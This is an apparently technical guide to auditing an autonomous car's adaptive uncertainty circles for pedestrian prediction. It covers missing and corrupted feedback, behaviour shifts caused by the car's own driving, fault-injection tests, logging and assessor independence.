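Some developers add a permanent second check to the car. *Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a monitor that looks for objects the main software has missed. It is meant to miss fewer than 0.2% of these objects and raise false alarms in fewer than 2% of cases. If 2% applied to each of the example car's ten cycles a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every 5 seconds on average, and the paper warns that false alarms can cause frequent, unwanted braking. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) says that a monitor simpler than the main software can detect only some of its errors. That paper concentrates on missed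 objects and on critical errors in position and speed. An error of 0.5 m/s in a pedestrian's speed shifts her predicted position by a metre after 2 seconds. The assessor should ask the developer which errors the monitor cannot detect, and should not accept the monitor as evidence of protection against them.

### Missing and false scores

The car can score a 2-second prediction only if it tracks the same person for 2 seconds. Fortune (2019) reports that in the Tempe crash, the software reclassified the woman several times and discarded her tracking history each time. An adaptive circle in that car might have received few or no scores for her, although the predictions were badly wrong.

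The largest errors may be the most likely to go unscored. A tracker usually links a new detection to a known person only if it is close to that person's predicted position. If a man turns round behind a van and comes out on the unexpected side, the tracker may register him as a new person, in which case the earlier prediction is never scored. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the system receives the true answer only when that answer falls within its bound.

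*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts quantile tracking to missing scores by dividing each correction by the probability of observing the outcome. If the car observes half of all outcomes, an observed miss adds 0.099 m instead of 0.0495 m. In a test on Amazon's share price with only 10% of the true values revealed, coverage stayed near its target with small and medium step sizes, but a large step size produced very wide intervals.

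This correction works only if the car is equally likely to observe hits and misses under the same conditions. Suppose it observes the outcomes of 95% of hits but only 50% of misses. The rule then brings the observed miss rate to 1%, while the true rate is 1.9%. Larger corrections do not help, because they increase the effects of hits and misses by the same factor. The developer should therefore record why each score is missing, and the assessor should stage crossings in which actors change direction while hidden. The car fails if it records a hit for an actor who ended up outside the circle, or if a prediction is missing from the log without a recorded reason.

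The update rule may also receive false reports of hits and misses because of noise, sensor faults or deliberate interference. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) gives a limit on how far the miss rate can then stray from its target. The limit includes a term for the imbalance between false misses and false hits, which does not shrink with time if one kind keeps outnumbering the other by a constant share of predictions.

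With a 1% target, even a few false reports matter. If 2% of hits are reported to the rule as misses, a circle that never misses still has a reported miss rate of 2%, so the radius grows by an average of 0.5 mm per prediction. Without a maximum, it would grow by 18 m in an hour. This fault would soon stop the car. If half of all misses are reported as hits, the circle becomes too small and the true miss rate settles at 2%. The car's coverage figure would not reveal this fault, because the reported miss rate would still be 1%.

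One remedy Wang and colleagues propose is to ignore reports that cannot be true. When the radius is at least as large as the greatest possible error, a reported miss must be false. This test does not work for the example car, because its errors can reach 5 m and its radius cannot exceed 2.5 m.

Another of their remedies is to issue test bounds with a known outcome. A bound that contains everything must produce a hit, and an empty one must produce a miss. A car should not drive with an empty circle, but its software could run dummy circles through the scoring code without passing them to the planner. They did not test this variant, which is inferred from their method. If 2% of hits were reported as misses, and the car checked one all-inclusive dummy circle with each prediction, the first false report would appear after about 5 seconds on average. The dummy circles test how the software reports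 a comparison, not whether the positions are right, so they would not reveal the turned camera.

### Errors that depend on the car's own driving

The feedback loop described under the EU AI Act, in which pedestrians step out because the car gives way, can also work in reverse. If the car drives assertively, pedestrians may wait for it, which makes them easy to predict and shrinks the circle.

Binny and Dixit (2025) note in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that developers typically train a predictor on data from a vehicle whose planner ignored uncertainty. When the planner starts to keep clear of the circles that represent uncertainty, other road users respond differently, and the recorded errors no longer represent their behaviour. Binny and Dixit call this change in behaviour an endogenous distribution shift. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) raises a similar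 objection to calibration data from simulations that contain only people, because people react differently to a robot than to each other.

Binny and Dixit's solution is to drive with a fixed radius, record how others behave, calculate a new radius from those records and repeat. They prove that the process settles if each change in the radius leads to a smaller change in the next round. Suppose increasing the radius by 10 cm changes people's behaviour enough to add another 5 cm at the next calibration. Further rounds add 2.5 cm, 1.25 cm and so on, for a total increase of 20 cm. If the first 10 cm led to 11 cm more, the radius would keep growing until it reached a limit.

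An assessor can measure this effect by having the car drive the same streets on days with similar weather and crowds, with the radius fixed at 1.2 m on some days and 2.5 m on others. If 99% of errors are below 1.2 m with the small circle and below 1.5 m with the large one, increasing the radius by 1.3 m has added 0.3 m to the errors. The effect is then well below the level at which the radius and the errors would keep increasing each other.

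The published evidence for this approach comes from simulations with two or three agents, where its success rate was up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods. The other agents planned their movements with the same kind of software as the tested agent, so the results are weak evidence of how the approach would perform around real pedestrians.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, try to keep every stage of such a process safe. They start with a radius large enough to be safe, 2 m in their example of a car and a pedestrian, and then recalibrate in stages, each time adding an allowance for how far people's paths could change in response to the new driving plan. The allowance assumes that small changes in driving cause only small changes in people's behaviour. This is doubtful for a pedestrian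 deciding whether to cross, since a slightly slower car might change her mind.

Their method also needs about 15,000 recorded encounters at every stage to produce a radius with a 1% target and 95% confidence in the calibration. A developer could hardly collect that many after each change to the planner, so comparing two fixed radii is a more realistic requirement, although it proves less.

### Step size, restarts and memory

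The approved constants are easy to check in the software, but the assessor also has to look for values that change without appearing on the list. Many developers tie the step size to the largest recent error, which Zhao and colleagues found gave better coverage than a constant step. Past errors then also affect the size of later adjustments. For example, if the step is one tenth of the largest recent error and the tracker confuses two people, recording an error of 10 m, the step becomes 1 m. Each miss then adds almost a metre until the false error is no longer recent. In Zhao and colleagues' share-price test, the look-back period was 100 time steps, which would be 10 seconds for the car.

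Resetting the radius at the start of each trip weakens the long-run guarantee. Suppose there is no maximum radius, and every trip lasts 20 minutes and starts with a radius of 1.2 m. Errors could grow during a trip until the radius reaches about 5 m. The algebra then permits 77 more misses than the 120 the target allows, a miss rate of 1.6%. If the same happened after every reset, the average over all trips would never approach 1%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually operate for limited periods, while the guarantee concerns the long run. The developer should therefore report the miss rate for each trip as well as for the whole fleet.

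If the car carries its radius from one place to the next, the assessor should have it drive from a quiet suburb into a market and back. Switching the car off and on in the market tests the restart.

People can also influence the radius on purpose. Somebody who keeps starting and stopping beside the car could cause 27 misses and push the radius from its minimum to its maximum. Shrinking it by walking steadily is the more dangerous attack, but the minimum keeps the radius from falling below 1.2 m. The developer could limit how many misses count from one person, but the rule would then respond more slowly to a real change, and the algebra behind the guarantee would no longer apply. The assessor should ask for a test in which two actors try for ten minutes to stop the car or shrink the radius.

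### From the circle to the brakes

The 1% target applies to each circle, not to the car as a whole. With ten people in view, the chance that at least one is outside their circle could be as high as 10%. Groß and colleagues note that a designer who relies on several uncertain quantities has to divide the permitted uncertainty among them, which makes each safety margin larger. For a total of 1% across ten pedestrians, each circle may miss only 0.1% of the time, so the fixed radius becomes the largest of the 999 calibration errors instead of the 990th smallest. Groß and colleagues also find that a fixed division is not optimal in every situation. For example, a pedestrian far from the car's course does not need the same share as one at the kerb.

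A planner that works with a circle of radius 1.2 m may fail when the radius is 2.5 m. Suppose the car stops a metre short of the small circle. If the circle then grows to its maximum, the front of the car is 0.3 m inside it, and no course keeps the whole car outside. The same happens when a person walks up to a stationary car. The planner must be able to stay still then, instead of searching for an escape route or reporting an error. Planners do fail to find paths in practice, as the frisbee-dodging drone's often did.

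The fallback needs its own evidence because it can also cause harm. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems because the software could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash. According to NHTSA (2023), this extra movement could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. A similar problem could arise if the example car's predictions were judged unreliable in a crowd and the fallback drove it to the kerb, towards the people whose movements it could not predict. Stopping in place would usually be safer in a crowd, but not on tram tracks. The assessor should trigger the fallback in several kinds of places and check where the car ends up.

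### An audit with injected faults

Some of these faults are too rare or dangerous to wait for, so the assessor has to create them. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) recreated several realistic perception failures in a driving simulator and tested monitors on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The monitors outperformed the comparison methods and needed very little computing time. A simulator also gives the assessor, but not the tested software, the true position of every pedestrian. However, it contains only the faults and behaviour that somebody has programmed.

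The thresholds in the table are illustrative and do not come from a standard. Checks, or parts of checks, marked "Inference" are based on reasoning about the example car, not on a published test or guidance.

| Claim | Test | Pass criterion (illustrative) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects the people it must avoid | People label every pedestrian in 300 randomly chosen encounters | No undetected pedestrian within braking distance | *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* for random selection, otherwise inference |
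| A shared sensor fault does not go unnoticed | Rotate the camera data by 3 degrees | Alarm within 2 seconds | Inference, prompted by the bus crash |
| Every prediction gets a score or a recorded reason | Actors change direction while hidden in 100 staged crossings | No false hit and no unexplained gap | Zhao and colleagues for the effect of missing scores, test by inference |
| The car notices false reports | Turn 2% of hits into misses | Alarm within 30 seconds | Wang and colleagues |
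| The car notices frozen scores | Repeat an error score of 0.4 m indefinitely | Alarm after 10 identical scores, and no further shrinking | Wang and colleagues for persistent faults, test by inference |
| The car copes with a sudden shift | Raise all errors to 2.0 m | At most 40 misses in a row, and no contact with a dummy | Inference |
| Quiet driving does not make the car unsafe | Five minutes of steady walkers, then a dummy runs out | No contact in 59 runs | Inference |
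| The circle does not drive its own growth | Compare fixed radii of 1.2 m and 2.5 m on the same streets | The 99% error differs by less than 0.65 m | Binny and Dixit, test by inference |
| The planner is safe with the largest circle | Actors approach the moving and the stationary car | The car stops in time and never moves towards them | Drone experiment, test by inference |
| The fallback is safe | Trigger it in a crowd, at a junction and on tram tracks | No movement towards people, and no stop on the tracks | NHTSA for the hazard, test by inference |
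| An investigator can reconstruct the circle | Recalculate the radius at 100 random moments | Every result within 1 mm of the logged value | Burton and McDermid for recording, test by inference |

Frozen scores are dangerous because they can look like the scores of good predictions. If the software kept repeating 0.4 m, every prediction would count as a hit, and the circle would shrink to its minimum. Real scores hardly ever agree to the millimetre ten times in a row, even for a person standing still, because sensors are noisy. The assessor should also test this fault together with the sudden shift. Every prediction would then miss, but the log would show only hits and the circle would stay at its minimum.

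The criterion for the sudden shift has two parts because the test can fail for two reasons. With the 2-second delay, the approved rule should miss 37 times in a row. More than 40 misses would mean the software does not follow the rule. If the car follows the rule and still hits the dummy, the rule or the car's other protection is inadequate, and correcting the code will not help.

Five minutes of quiet driving are enough because the radius reaches its minimum within that time. With a constant step size, the update rule stores only the current radius and the 20 predictions not yet scored. A rule that also stores 999 errors has many more possible states, so the assessor would need more varied sequences of streets. Even 59 runs without contact support only a claim that the chance of contact is below 5% per run.

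### Logs, reassessment and independence

To reconstruct a circle after a crash, an investigator needs a log of each prediction's time, predicted point, and radius, the pedestrian's track number, and the later score or the reason it is missing. The investigator also needs the software version, the constants, and the starting radius of the trip. At 100 bytes per prediction, the log takes 3.6 MB for an hour with one pedestrian in view and 36 MB with ten, far less than camera recordings.

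The car should store the radius itself as well as the hits and misses. If the log lost a single miss, a recalculated radius would be 5 cm too small until it next reached a limit. The recorder must also cover a long enough period. A large circle can take more than four minutes to shrink to its minimum, so keeping only the last 30 seconds would preserve the radius but not the events that caused it. The log contains only the car's own interpretation of events, so investigators also need raw sensor data from around each miss and from random moments.

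After the bus crash, a review of software release records identified 300 driving systems with the same fault, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*. Release records would not be enough for an adaptive circle, because cars with identical software can have different radii. The manufacturer would need the logs to find out which cars were most exposed.

Burton and McDermid recommend that an assurance case state in advance how often somebody will review it or which events will trigger a review. It should also specify how far reality may differ from each claim before the claim no longer holds. They wrote in 2023 that they knew of no public data on such monitoring in the car industry. They also ask how to distinguish a real deterioration from a temporary effect that will correct itself. This is especially difficult for an adaptive circle, because its coverage can recover while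 the cause of the deterioration remains.

We infer that an assessor should reopen the assessment after any change to the network, the tracker, the sensors or their mounting, the update rule, or the places where the car may drive. A change to the planner should count too, even if the predictor is unchanged, because Binny and Dixit's argument implies that people may react differently and the old errors may no longer apply. Operating data could also trigger a review. Illustrative triggers are that the share of unscored predictions doubles within a month, a circle spends more than 1% of a week at its maximum, or the labelled sample clearly differs from the car's own record. A collision or a harmful fallback should trigger a review immediately.

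Burton and McDermid mention that regulators could require third-party assessment against existing standards before deployment. An assessor from a separate company is still not independent in practice if it runs the developer's scoring code on data the developer selected, because it will reproduce the developer's mistakes. The assessor would do better to write new scoring code from the published formula, choose the random moments after the developer has frozen the software, and keep the injected faults secret until the test. The developer still has to supply the car, the raw data and a way to inject the faults.

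The assessor should also stay out of the design. If the car fails the sudden-shift test and the assessor recommends a step size of 0.1 m, somebody else should judge whether that value is safe.
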